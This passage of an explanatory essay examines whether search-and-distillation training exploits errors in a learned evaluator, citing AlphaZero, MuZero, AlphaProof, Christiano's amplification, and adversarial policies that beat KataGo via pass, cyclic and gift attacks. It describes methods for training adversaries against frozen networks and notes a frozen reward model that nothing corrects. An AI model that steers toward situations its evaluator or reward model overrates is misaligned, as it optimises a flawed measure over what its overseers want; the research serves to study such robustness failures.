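The argument that exploration puts bad solutions in the data only partly applies here. In the example, the bad move appeared in the data 24 per cent of the time under either evaluator. That was enough for the network to inherit the move when an advanced pawn marked the positions, but not when nothing marked them.

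### Keeping the search on familiar ground

The remaining argument is that a policy can protect a player that keeps its search by restricting which lines the search considers. If the policy favours familiar kinds of position, the search will spend most of its simulations where the evaluator is well trained. In AlphaZero the policy and value heads learn from the same games, so moves with high policy probability usually lead to positions similar to those the value head was trained on. The search makes few visits to unfamiliar positions, where errors tend to be largest, and errors at positions it never evaluates cannot affect its choice of move.

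The PUCT rule gives an idea of how tight this restriction is. Let the constant be 5, and suppose the best move has a policy probability of 0.9, an average value of 0.2 and nearly all the visits so far. Count the value of an unvisited move as 0. The search will try such a move within N simulations only if the policy gives it a probability above roughly

$$\frac{0.2}{5\sqrt{N}} + \frac{0.9}{1+N}$$

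The threshold is about one in 400 with 800 simulations and about one in 6,500 with 80,000. A policy can thus protect a small search from a move by giving it almost no probability, but this protection gradually disappears as the search grows. The noise that AlphaZero adds to its training searches also weakens the protection. Experiments are needed to determine how well policies restrain searches in practice, particularly with planners that learn their own models.

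However, one reader of the Conjecture post suggested that using a network to propose plans might make a system behave more like a direct optimizer. The reader imagined a direct optimizer that uses a network to propose a few high-level plans, scores their outcomes, and then repeats the process for the details. The proposals save it from searching an impossibly large tree, so it can plan much further ahead. A policy that narrows the search also deepens it, and deeper lines may reach unfamiliar situations even when each move along the way looks ordinary.

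Familiarity also doesn't guarantee accuracy when both sides in self-play share an error. More importantly, the argument requires a policy that learned from something other than the search it is meant to restrain. In the three-move example, the original policy restrained the search only while that policy stayed fixed. A policy trained on human games, or on searches run when the evaluator was reliable, could provide this restraint, but expert iteration retrains the policy on the search's own output after every round.

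If a developer distilled only once, the network in the three-move example would still play the best move, while a search nine times as large, with λ a third as big, would choose the overrated one. Distillation protects this network because it preserves the choices of a search that was too small to be badly misled.

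## The case that it depends on what corrects the evaluator

The worked examples on both sides kept the evaluator fixed while the policy trained. A third view holds that the answer depends on this assumption. Distillation only passes the search's choices on to the network, so it neither causes nor cures exploitation. If the results of those choices change the evaluator's scores, the preference for an overrated option dies out, but otherwise it stays or grows.

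No single author sets out the whole view, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) states part of it. The researchers trained opponents to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does. They thought its weaknesses might be hard to find because easy exploits "will tend to have already been found by self-play training". They also note that an idealized form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The quoted remark is about weaknesses an opponent could find. It is an inference that the remark also applies to overrated moves found by the program's own search, but a fairly safe one, since the program plays those moves in training and records who won.

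### Correction by look-ahead

An evaluator's mistake about a position matters less if the search looks past the position and scores what follows. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, begin with the standard calculation for one step of look-ahead:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \big( r(s,a) + \gamma V_k(s') \big)$$

Here r is the real reward for action a, s′ is the situation it leads to, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Suppose the evaluator V₀ is wrong by at most ε₀ in any situation. After one step, its guess about s′ has replaced its guess about s, and the error counts only γ times as much. Taking the maximum cannot push the error beyond the worst error among the actions. After H steps, with V* for the true value under the best play,

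$$|V_H(s) - V^*(s)| \le \gamma^H \varepsilon_0$$

The search still prefers plans that end in situations the evaluator overrates, but discounting limits how much the overrating can add to a plan's score. With γ at 0.9, twenty steps reduce the error to 12 per cent of its original size. The protection is much weaker at 0.997, the discount Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) used to train MuZero on Atari games in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. At that discount, twenty steps leave 94 per cent of the error, and halving it takes about 230 steps.

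The bound requires exact rewards and a search that tries every action at every step. A Go game can open with about 130,000 different sequences of two moves, far more than AlphaZero's 800 simulations can cover. Shah and colleagues prove that a selective tree search adds a further error, which shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of simulations. Their theorem assumes that the search tries every available action at least once in each position it passes through, so it does not cover PUCT, which can miss a good move if the policy gives it a tiny probability.

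Schrittwieser and colleagues set the discount γ to 1 for board games, with no reward before the end, so γ^H is 1 at any search depth H. A search that stops before the end of the game therefore has no guaranteed reduction in error. A line that reaches the end can still correct the evaluator, because AlphaZero then uses the result determined by the rules.

The search averages simulation results, which cancels random errors but also means that even an exact result takes time to affect the choice of move. Suppose 99 simulations through a pawn push return 0.6 and the next one finds a forced loss, worth −1. The average falls only to 0.58, whereas minimax would lower the move's value to −1 at once. The search then sends more simulations to the opponent's winning reply, and the average keeps falling.

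### Correction by the results of play

AlphaZero's other correction comes after the game, when the value head trains on the result. In the three-move example, the first round of training raised the bad move's probability to 0.34, so about 34 of every 100 training games that reach the position now play it. The evaluator scores the move at 0.80, which predicts about 27 wins from those games, but the program wins only about 10.

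If retraining the evaluator lowers the bad move's score to 0.30 and leaves the other two at 0.58 and 0.56, the second round multiplies the bad move's probability by about 20 and the others by about 330 and 270. The bad move's probability falls from 0.34 to about 0.03, whereas with the frozen evaluator it rose to 0.83. The policy's expected win chance recovers from 0.49 to about 0.58, slightly above the 0.57 it started with.

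The new score does not have to be accurate. Any score below about 0.57 would lower the move's probability in the next round, because the move would then look worse than the average of the other two.

Distillation speeds up the correction here. The original policy would have played the bad move in about 5 games out of 100, and the distilled one plays it in 34, which gives the value head many more losses to learn from. When the evaluator underrates a move, distillation slows the correction, because the policy plays the move less and less and the value head has fewer games from which to learn that the score is too low.

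Correction also has to keep pace with the policy. If each round of retraining closes only a fifth of the remaining gap between the bad move's score and its true value, the move's probability over eight rounds is 0.34, 0.64, 0.74, 0.70, 0.53, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. The policy eventually recovers, but a developer who stopped after the third round would keep a policy with a win chance of about 0.38, even though the evaluator had improved in every round.

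*Compile to Compress* (2026) describes a loop of this kind for proving theorems. The loop first trains a value function on the results of a random tree search. In each later round, the latest version guides the search, and the results are added to the training data for the next version. The data therefore come from proof attempts that the current value function favours, which should include some that it overestimates.

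### What corrects the evaluator in different systems

The first, second and fourth rows of the table describe particular systems. The planner and the language model stand for common arrangements.

| System | What it searches against | What trains the evaluator | What corrects errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Exact rules, with the value head scoring unfinished positions | Results of self-play games | Finished games, during search and in training |
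| MuZero | A learned model and value head | Final results in board games; in Atari, real rewards plus a later search estimate | Real results and rewards, in training only |
| Planner with a learned model | Predicted situations and rewards | Recorded experience | New experience, if the agent keeps collecting it |
| AlphaProof | Proof steps that a formal checker executes, with learned value estimates | Earlier searches for proofs and disproofs | The checker, which accepts or rejects each proof |
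| Language model with a frozen reward model | The reward model's scores | Human ratings collected beforehand | Nothing during training |

MuZero's search uses the rules only to find the legal moves in the current position. It then simulates each move with its learned model, and it uses the value head's estimate even when a line runs past the end of the game. Look-ahead can therefore correct the value head only as far as the model is right. In board games, training on final results provides the correction. In Atari, the value head's training target is the sum of several steps of real rewards and the search's estimate of the rest, so part of the target comes from the evaluator that the target is supposed to correct.

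AlphaProof has the most exact correction of the five. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), it couples a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's algorithm and searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that it also has a value network in AlphaZero's style. If that network overrates a dead end, the search wastes time there but produces no proof. Google DeepMind reinforces the language model with proofs the system has found and verified, so the wasted search should not affect the model's training. AlphaZero's policy head, by contrast, also learns from lost games.

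Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built *Reap*, an open prover along the same lines. Reap rejects Lean's "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. Its search can also mark a theorem as solved when it isn't, because some steps put off part of the proof. Reap therefore replays the chosen steps from the beginning and has Lean check the complete proof. Only proofs that pass become training data for the policy and the value head.

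This arrangement does not correct every error. Reap's value head estimates how many more steps a proof needs, but it learns only from successful proofs. It sees no examples of unprovable goals, so it may keep overrating some dead ends, which wastes search time. The step count is also an imperfect measure of effort. After reinforcement learning, Reap's proofs had fewer steps, but each step did more work, often by calling automatic solvers. Wang, Ren and colleagues attribute the shorter proofs partly to a better choice of intermediate results and partly to this extra computation. Training a policy to minimize steps, regardless of how much computation each one takes, rewards it for packing more into each step.

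Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement matches the question someone meant to ask. Google DeepMind trained a model to translate about a million informal problems into Lean for practice, and had people translate the Olympiad problems. A mistranslated practice problem is still a valid exercise, but mistranslating a question that someone wants answered can lead to a correct proof of a different statement.

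### Whether repeated distillation preserves alignment

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compared AlphaGo Zero with his own proposal in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). In capability amplification, a developer starts with a weak policy and calls it many times to get a better answer than one call would give, for example by splitting a question into parts and having the policy answer each. The developer then trains the policy to give the better answer directly, and repeats the process. In AlphaGo Zero, tree search plays the part of the repeated calls.

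Christiano points out that such a system does not simply optimize a reward. It converges towards a fixed point of an operator that improves policies, meaning a policy that the operator no longer changes. Under the exponential update in the earlier examples, a policy stops changing only when all the moves it still plays have the same score. The three-move policy therefore converges to the overrated move with a frozen evaluator and to the best move with the corrected scores, so correction changes the fixed point.

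For the process to be safe, he says, the starting policy must be close enough to aligned, meaning roughly that it tries to do what its overseers want, and each round of amplification must preserve that. He thinks letting a policy think longer might preserve alignment, but tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world would not. A commenter explained that strong optimization of an imperfect measure of what people want does not preserve alignment. The commenter added that the training step must also be safe, and expected this to be the hardest part.

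Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected to assuming that a system made of aligned parts is itself aligned. Each part might carry out a small piece of an optimization algorithm without understanding what the whole was being used for.

A commenter on Christiano's post came close to the third view, arguing that tree search works as amplification in Go because someone eventually wins the game, which keeps the policy from "departing reality entirely". Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this sense, and more likely to be stable, than amplification in general.

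The LessWrong user fig pointed out in *fig's shortform* that AlphaGo Zero's search ends each simulation with the network's estimate of a position. It doesn't use rollouts, which are complete games played out to see who wins, although Christiano's post says it does. Most of that grounding must therefore come from training on the winners of real games. A system that copied AlphaGo Zero's search without that training would keep the part that exploits errors and lose most of what corrects them.

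### Situations that training does not visit

Results correct the evaluator only in situations that training reaches, and in similar ones to which the network generalizes. Shah and colleagues prove that repeated search and learning brings the error below any chosen level, but their algorithm avoids this limit on correction by sampling situations uniformly from the whole space. If ten numbers describe a situation, halving the error takes their algorithm roughly 16,000 times as many samples, and any method needs at least about 4,000 times as many in the worst case.

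Expert iteration instead trains on the situations that arise in its own play. AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go, so a situation that arises once in a million games would have appeared in about 21 of them. The value head's loss is averaged over all its training positions, so training does little to correct its errors in such a rare situation.

Whether the search or the policy plays the training games also matters for a policy that will later run without search. AlphaZero trains on games played by the search, but a policy playing alone will make mistakes that lead to positions the search would have avoided. When Anthony and colleagues collected further positions for their Hex network, they let the apprentice choose the moves, partly because this gave positions closer to those it would meet in its own games.

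Self-play is least likely to correct an error when exposing it takes several unlikely moves in a row. Suppose White's position looks winning but loses to a plan of five quiet moves by Black. Each move has a 2 per cent chance of being played, and the evaluator's estimate of Black's chances doesn't improve until all five have been played. Black completes the plan in about one in 300 million games that reach the position, so the error could survive any practical amount of self-play. Because White wins nearly all the other games, the evaluator's high estimate accurately predicts the results between copies of the program, but it can be badly wrong against an opponent who knows the plan.

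Developers can direct training towards the situations they care about. During the 2024 Olympiad, Google DeepMind had AlphaProof generate variations of each contest problem and train on their proofs until it found a full solution. This works when developers know which problem they need to solve, so they would have to find a blind spot before they could correct it in the same way.

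## What happened when Go programs met opponents trained to beat them

Developers can look for unknown blind spots by training an opponent to find them. Wang and colleagues did this with KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public at the time. KataGo trains the way AlphaZero does, so its network playing without search is a distilled policy. The network they attacked had played about 57 million training games and used the equivalent of at least 15,900 days of computing on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. The researchers estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than 128 search visits per move.

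The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any player. Its advantage comes from training, when it can submit any position to the victim's network and read the output. It cannot see the network's weights, and the victim does not adapt. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access.

A program with longer training or deeper search would also beat an older KataGo, and the researchers did not want to count that as an attack. They therefore tracked how much compute the adversary used and looked for circular results, where the adversary beats the victim but loses to players the victim would easily beat. An adversary that wins this way is exploiting a specific weakness in the victim, since it does not play Go well.

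### Training an adversary by search

In victim-play, the researchers' variant of self-play, the adversary plays against a frozen victim. It learns only from positions where it is the adversary's turn, because its purpose is to beat the victim, not imitate it. The rest of the training loop is the same as AlphaZero's.

Ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the searching player would. The researchers' version, adversarial MCTS, applies the PUCT rule only on the adversary's turns. On the victim's turns, it samples a move from the probabilities given by the victim's own network. It can therefore find lines of play that work against this particular victim, including ones that most opponents would refute.

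The simplest form of adversarial MCTS, which also takes the least compute, models the victim as if it played without search, so it underestimates a victim that does search. A recursive form runs the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns in the adversary's search. This predicts the victim much better but multiplies the compute by the victim's number of visits. An adversary with 600 visits facing a victim with 4,096 would need up to 2.5 million network evaluations per move, so the researchers mostly used the simpler form.

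The adversary's network started from random weights and was much smaller than the victim's, with 6 blocks of layers against 40. A random network loses practically every game to a strong program, so it has few wins to learn from. KataGo's training method helps a little, because the network also learns to predict details such as who will own each point on the board, and it can learn these from lost games. Training also followed a curriculum. The adversary first played an early, weak version of KataGo without search and moved on to a later version whenever it was winning more than half its games. Once it could beat the final version, the victim's search increased in stages from 2 visits per move to 131,072, and the win rate needed to advance rose to 75 per cent.

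The simpler of the two main adversaries took about 20 GPU-days to train, or 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train its victim, KataGo. The stronger one took about 2,220 GPU-days, or 14 per cent. It played only a million games, less than 2 per cent as many as KataGo had, but many were against a victim that searched heavily, and those games took a lot of computing.

### The pass attack

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. A player may pass, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. Under the rules used in these experiments, a player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty crossing in a region that borders only their stones. A single enemy stone inside a region can therefore stop its empty crossings from scoring, even if the stone has no real chance of surviving. White gets 6.5 extra points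 for moving second, which also rules out draws.

The simpler adversary, called the pass-adversary, secures one corner and scatters stones through the much larger area that the victim controls. The victim could capture those stones and win easily if it kept playing, but it passes, apparently because its network rates the game as already won. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The victim scores nothing for its area because enemy stones remain there, while the adversary scores its corner, which contains no enemy stones. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games this way against KataGo without search.

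The victim's value head was as wrong as its policy head. In a sample of 250 games, it estimated the victim's chance of winning after the victim's last move at more than 99.5 per cent, when the true figure was 1.2 per cent. It predicted an average lead of about 135 points, although the victim was one move from losing by an average of 86. The adversary's value head, which had learned from such games, estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6 per cent, which was almost exactly right.

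KataGo lost under the rules that were most common in its training, which varied the rules from game to game. Some observers attributed the defeats to a human convention. People usually agree at the end of a game on which stones are dead and remove them, so a human in KataGo's position might reasonably pass. KataGo has optional settings for playing this way, but the researchers had switched them off.

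A little search is enough to avoid the trap, which is only two moves deep. The victim passes, the adversary passes, and the game ends and is scored. When the search follows this line, it finds the actual result, a loss, and uses that instead of the value head's optimistic estimate. Against a victim with 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15 per cent. It rose to 88 per cent when the researchers let the adversary simulate those 8 visits accurately, but fell to 8 per cent at 16 visits. From 32 visits upward, the adversary could no longer exploit the victim.

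The researchers then blocked the attack with a hand-written rule that stops the victim from passing while it still has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against this victim, which plays about as well as the original. They trained a new adversary to see whether it could find another weakness.

### The cyclic attack

The new adversary's method depends on how capture works in Go. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. If the opponent occupies the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. Strong players constantly judge whether a large group is safe, meaning the opponent cannot fill all its liberties.

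The cyclic-adversary starts by building a small group that looks doomed. The victim surrounds it with stones that join into a ring, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. The victim has many chances to connect the ring to its other stones or capture some of the surrounding stones, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring, which is often large enough to decide the game immediately.

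In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. The adversary began the doomed group at move 20 and started to encircle Black at move 74. Until move 189, Black could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin, with moves the researchers say someone with a few months' experience might find. After that the ring was lost, and Black played another 109 moves with no chance of recovering.

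The victim's estimate of its chances of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of such a game and often collapses only one move before the capture. In some games it swings between near-certain victory and near-certain defeat before settling. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes victims whose estimates stay high many moves after the position has become hopeless.

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that this happens because information travels around the ring through the network's layers, and the network doesn't detect when it has come back to where it started. The network may then count the same liberties several times and evaluate the ring as very safe. The researchers tested whether the ring shape itself matters by changing one or two stones to break a ring while leaving the captures, the best moves and the winner essentially the same. Many versions of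 KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The clearest difference appeared in a few channels of the network's 26th layer, although the researchers don't claim that the fault begins there.

The adversary gives up most of the board to set its trap, so it wins or loses by large margins. *Cyclic attack*, a page of the researchers' game records, shows ten games against the defended victim with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost two by 155.5 and 231.5. The attack worked only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, the sizes on which the adversary managed to form a ring.

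The adversary is weak against people. A member of the team who was new to Go beat it in both colours, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and on a public Go server it settled at the rank of a novice after more than 2,300 games. KataGo beats professionals, an adversary beats KataGo, and a beginner beats the adversary. The researchers were looking for this circular pattern, which contradicts the idea that in real games strong players become easier to rank in a single order.

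Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The cyclic-adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman, though it had never trained against either and its search still assumed that it was playing KataGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer assistance, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was the strongest on its server, and he won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since used the same attack against several leading programs.

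### Win rates and the victim's search

A team mostly from DeepMind had asked a more general question about worst-case play. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues describe a method for estimating how much a perfect opponent could gain against a fixed agent. Once one player's policy is fixed, the other player faces an ordinary learning problem with a best solution, called a best response. If u is the average result of a game, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and b(π) is the best response to a policy π, the agent's exploitability in a two-player game is

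$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[u_1(b(\pi_2),\pi_2) + u_2(b(\pi_1),\pi_1)\big]$$

where the subscripts say which colour each side plays. Perfect play scores 0, and an agent that a best response always beats scores 1. This quantity concerns what an opponent can gain from an agent, so it differs from the exploitation of an evaluator by the agent's own search.

Nobody can compute a best response in Go, but any adversary gives a lower bound on a program's exploitability, because it can do no better than the best response. If an adversary wins a share w of games split evenly between the colours, exploitability is at least 2w − 1. The bound may be loose, and it is uninformative if the adversary is weak. In games where the exact best response is known, the method usually achieved at least 95 per cent of the possible reward against an opponent that played at random.

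Timbers and colleagues train adversaries against a fixed agent, using AlphaZero's network training and a search that takes the agent's moves from its own policy. Wang and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time. The best-known victim of Timbers and colleagues was a copy of AlphaZero trained for 800,000 steps, as many as the original, while their adversaries trained for 100,000. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero at 800 visits plays somewhere between the level of a top-300 human and slightly above the best human.

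| Victim | Visits per move | Adversary | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | None | Pass | 99.9% |
| KataGo | 8 | Pass, ignoring the victim's search | 15% |
| KataGo | 8 | Pass, simulating the victim's search | 88% |
| KataGo | None | Cyclic | 100% |
| KataGo, defended | None | Cyclic | 100% |
| KataGo | 4,096 | Cyclic | 97.3% |
| KataGo, defended | 4,096 | Cyclic | 95.7% |
| KataGo | 1 million | Cyclic | 82% |
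| KataGo | 10 million | Cyclic | 72% |
| AlphaZero | None | Timbers and colleagues' | 90% |
| AlphaZero | 800 | Timbers and colleagues' | 65% |

The figures for the cyclic-adversary at no search and 4,096 visits come from about 1,000 games each, and those at a million and ten million visits from 50 each. The ten-point difference between the last two could easily be chance, but the decline from 97 per cent to 82 or 72 is much too large for that. The victim also spread its search over 10 parallel threads at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million, and more threads make a search of a given size weaker.

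The lower bound on KataGo's exploitability is 0.95 at 4,096 visits and still 0.44 at ten million. The lower bound on AlphaZero's is 0.80 without search and 0.30 at 800 visits. The two programs faced different adversaries with different budgets, so the table does not show that AlphaZero is more robust.

Ten million visits per move is unrealistic in practice. It takes over an hour per move on expensive consumer hardware, and programs facing professionals in tournaments have used about a hundredth as many visits. The adversary had also never trained against a victim using more than 131,072 visits, so in these last results it faced a much stronger victim than any in its training.

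### The distilled network on its own

In each of these comparisons, KataGo or AlphaZero was easiest to beat when its policy network played without search. The difference can be very large even against an untrained opponent. Without search, a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random and passed whenever passing would win. With 4 visits per move, the network became hard to beat.

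That network was trained on more than a billion positions, using searches of up to 1,000 visits, but it still made a mistake that a search of 4 visits usually avoids. This is probably because self-play seldom produces boards where a player who is hopelessly behind has stones scattered all over. The search could handle such a board by looking one or two moves ahead, but the network had few examples to learn from.

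This weakens the claim that a distilled policy is safer because it stays close to its training data. An opponent chooses half the moves in a game, so it can steer the policy into positions that its training data did not contain. Millidge named misgeneralization as the main remaining risk for amortized agents, and an adversary can look for positions that cause it. Against an outside opponent, a policy without search also can't compute a fresh answer for an unfamiliar position.

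More search usually helped the victim, whereas we would expect it to hurt if the search were exploiting its own evaluator. KataGo's search follows the real rules of Go, so it can find the capture even when the network's estimate misses it. To see how much this matters, the researchers took ten positions from games that KataGo, playing with 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the cyclic-adversary. Pelrine had chosen each position as the last one from which the victim could still win. The researchers then searched these positions again with larger budgets and counted how often the search ranked a winning move first.

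| Visits | Winning move ranked first, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

The zero in the first row comes from how the positions were chosen, but the rest of the table shows what search adds. Later in its training, the KataGo network used in these games learned from searches of up to 1,500 visits. In most of these positions, a search more than three times as large still misplayed, so imitating the training search would not have taught the network to save the ring. The network could have learned this from game results through its value head, but only if rings had come up often enough, and they are very rare in normal play.

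The adversary can overcome some of this extra search. In 25 games against victims with modest search, the victim's last chance to save itself came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 games that the fully trained adversary won against victims using ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The adversary appears to have learned to set traps that a search must look further ahead to detect. With a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions tested from games it had lost with a million.

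There are two reasons to discount the advantage of search a little. First, to save compute, the adversary's search models the victim as if it did not search, so it predicts a victim without search best. An earlier version of the cyclic-adversary won all of its test games against a searching victim when it simulated the victim's search in full, but did worse with the simpler model. Some of the victim's apparent gain from search may therefore have come from the adversary mispredicting its moves. Second, the researchers point out that extra search might make KataGo less likely to form rings without making it any better at judging them. The ten positions best address both concerns, because each already contains a ring and involves no opponent.

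It is harder to say where the weakness came from. The comparison is between a network alone and the same network with search. It doesn't include a network trained without search, so it can't show whether distillation caused the blind spot. The mistakes look more like a shared blind spot than like bad moves copied from the search. They occur wherever the ring appears, both heads of the network make them, and a person could hardly have turned errors in scattered positions into a reliable method.

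Many of the repairs developers later tried, including retraining the network on ring positions and redesigning it, did not remove the weakness for good.

### The adversary as a distilled policy

The adversary was also trained by distilling search into a policy, and its training is closer than KataGo's to a loop with a frozen evaluator because its search looked for weaknesses in a target that did not adapt. The resemblance is only partial, since the adversary's value head learned from real wins and losses and was accurate, so the adversary was not exploiting errors in its own evaluator. Still, if a network can retain an exploit that search found in a fixed target, that is evidence that distillation can carry exploitation from search into a policy.

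Much of the exploit does seem to be learned by the adversary's network. In the analysed game, the adversary took more than a hundred moves to close its encirclement, far longer than a search of 600 visits can plan. The search can choose well among the next few moves, but the long-term aim of building a ring has to come from the network's learned preferences. The adversary also kept most of its strength when its search modelled the opponent incorrectly, winning 95.7 per cent of games against a defended victim that used 4,096 visits when the search assumed none.

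The researchers also varied the adversary's own search against a victim with 4,096 visits, playing about 150 games per setting. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits. More visits did not help and may have hurt. The researchers take this as a sign that its strategy does not benefit from looking further ahead. It has less to gain from more search than an ordinary Go program, which improves steadily, perhaps because its network already contains the plan and search is needed only to carry it out.

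Still, the network is clearly weaker without search. An adversary trained later won 13 per cent of its games without search. A player with a beginner's general skill would be expected to win almost no games against a superhuman program, so the network alone probably retains part of the exploit. The rest seems to depend on calculation. In four of ten lost games that the researchers examined, the cyclic-adversary could have captured the ring but did not. In some of these games, its search had assumed that the victim would not defend, and so treated an immediate capture as unnecessary.

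Against a victim with a million visits, the adversary lost 9 of 50 games, 5 of them after reaching a winning position. The researchers went back to the last winning position in each of those 5 games and let the adversary simulate the victim's search more and more faithfully. With 10 simulated victim visits, it found the right move in two positions. It needed 100 for a third, 10,000 for a fourth and 100,000 for the last. The adversary's network had led it to a winning position in all five games, but it needed a search with a good model of the victim to win.

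The pass-adversary depends on its search in a similar way, since it won far more games against a victim with 8 visits when its search simulated those visits. An adversary that plays without search cannot consult the victim's network, so it has to rely on whatever it has learned about how the victim tends to reply.

The argument about which errors a network can and cannot learn implies that the network should absorb what is predictable about the victim. A ring is easy to recognize, and KataGo misjudges it consistently. A weakness that lay in one exact sequence of moves, different in every position, would be much harder to distil. Pelrine's success supports this. He worked only from game records, with no access to the victim's network or the adversary's search, and learned a general strategy that he could adapt to positions the adversary had never reached. He could also read out captures as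 an expert, so his results are better evidence of how simple the exploit is than of how well an unaided network would carry it out.

The distilled exploit is narrow, however. During training, the pass-adversary's win rate against an older KataGo network fell to about 22 per cent while it was winning almost every game against the newest one. Adversaries trained against one version of KataGo generally did better against that version than against others, including weaker ones. The adversary network learned to exploit flaws specific to its target as well as a weakness that the versions share, and a policy trained against a frozen evaluator might likewise learn to exploit errors specific to that evaluator.

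### Whether KataGo's own search would find these errors

In the cyclic-adversary's games, KataGo's search preferred moves that left its ring in danger because of a wrong estimate. The games don't show whether the search would steer towards rings on its own because the value head overrates them, since the adversary provided the doomed group that KataGo surrounded to form the ring, then encircled the ring itself.

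Games between KataGo networks with no adversary provide some evidence that, in normal Go, KataGo's search corrects more errors than it exploits. Several versions gained strength at a similar, steady rate as the number of visits increased. For one of them, going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits added an estimated 834 Elo points, or about 150 per doubling.

But the ratings come from games among networks with a common history, so they would not reveal a mistake that all the networks share. KataGo had been available since 2019, and many players and analysts had used it, but the researchers know of no one who exploited the weakness before the adversary exposed it. This suggests that the program rarely ran into trouble with rings on its own, though it might also mean that nobody who saw it happen recognized a pattern.

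The researchers came closer to a test without an adversary by having KataGo play both sides of a position they had drawn up by hand. Black can always win by answering each White threat with an obvious connection, but has to do so every time over a long sequence. Black lost 40 per cent of the games. Because the researchers chose the starting position, this shows that KataGo mishandles such boards, but not that its search would steer play towards them.

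## Why repairs to the Go programs did not hold

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began repairing the program after researchers discovered the cyclic attack. Each repair tests an explanation of the blind spot. If KataGo misjudges rings of stones because they rarely occur in its training games, adding more of them to the training should help. If its kind of network cannot detect rings, a different kind might be able to. If self-play is at fault because both sides share the same misjudgement, the program may need to train against different opponents.

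Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, evaluated Wu's repair and two of their own. They froze each repaired program and trained new adversaries against it, using the method that had produced the cyclic attack. To save compute, they usually started from an existing adversary. They counted a repair as a failure if little compute was enough to train an adversary that beat the program, or if the program still made game-losing mistakes that a person would avoid.

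### Adding cyclic positions to the training games

From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games began from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's games. The program played both sides from there, so its value head could learn who wins when a ring is in danger from the results. Wu later added positions that online players had found, and the share rose to a few tenths of a per cent.

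These shares are small, but the training run generated about 870 million training positions between the start of the repair and December 2023. If seeded games supplied positions in proportion to their number, 0.08 per cent comes to about 700,000 positions and 0.3 per cent to about 2.6 million.

The repaired networks stopped losing to the original adversary. But Wang and colleagues retrained that adversary against a network from May 2023, and it won 47 per cent of games when the network used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues continued the training against later networks, and the adversary won 65 per cent of games against the one from December 2023.

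They also found an unrelated weakness in the December network, which they called the gift attack. It depends on the positional superko rule, which forbids recreating an earlier board position. The victim plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. The victim would normally take one stone back, but here the rule forbids the recapture, and the adversary uses the extra move to save a large group that should have died. Even without the rule, the victim would gain nothing from the gift. KataGo had trained under superko, and its network receives an input marking the forbidden moves.

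The gift adversary won 91 per cent of games against the network at 512 visits, though the network is already superhuman at 64. The adversary's win rate fell steeply beyond about 1,000 visits. The damage comes a small, fixed number of moves after the gift, so a larger search finds it, whereas in the cyclic attack the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to the training games. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic adversary for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the victim. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536.

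Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had learned the original attack by hand, also found this one easy to copy. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page of the team's annotated games, he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He needed more than 20 attempts at 512 visits with the narrower attack that had worked against that network.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

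Wu's repair dealt with attacks that someone had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to keep finding new attacks and training against them until none were left. They started with the June 2022 network that the cyclic adversary had first beaten. In each round, the victim network played 18 per cent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved victim. The team repeated this nine times.

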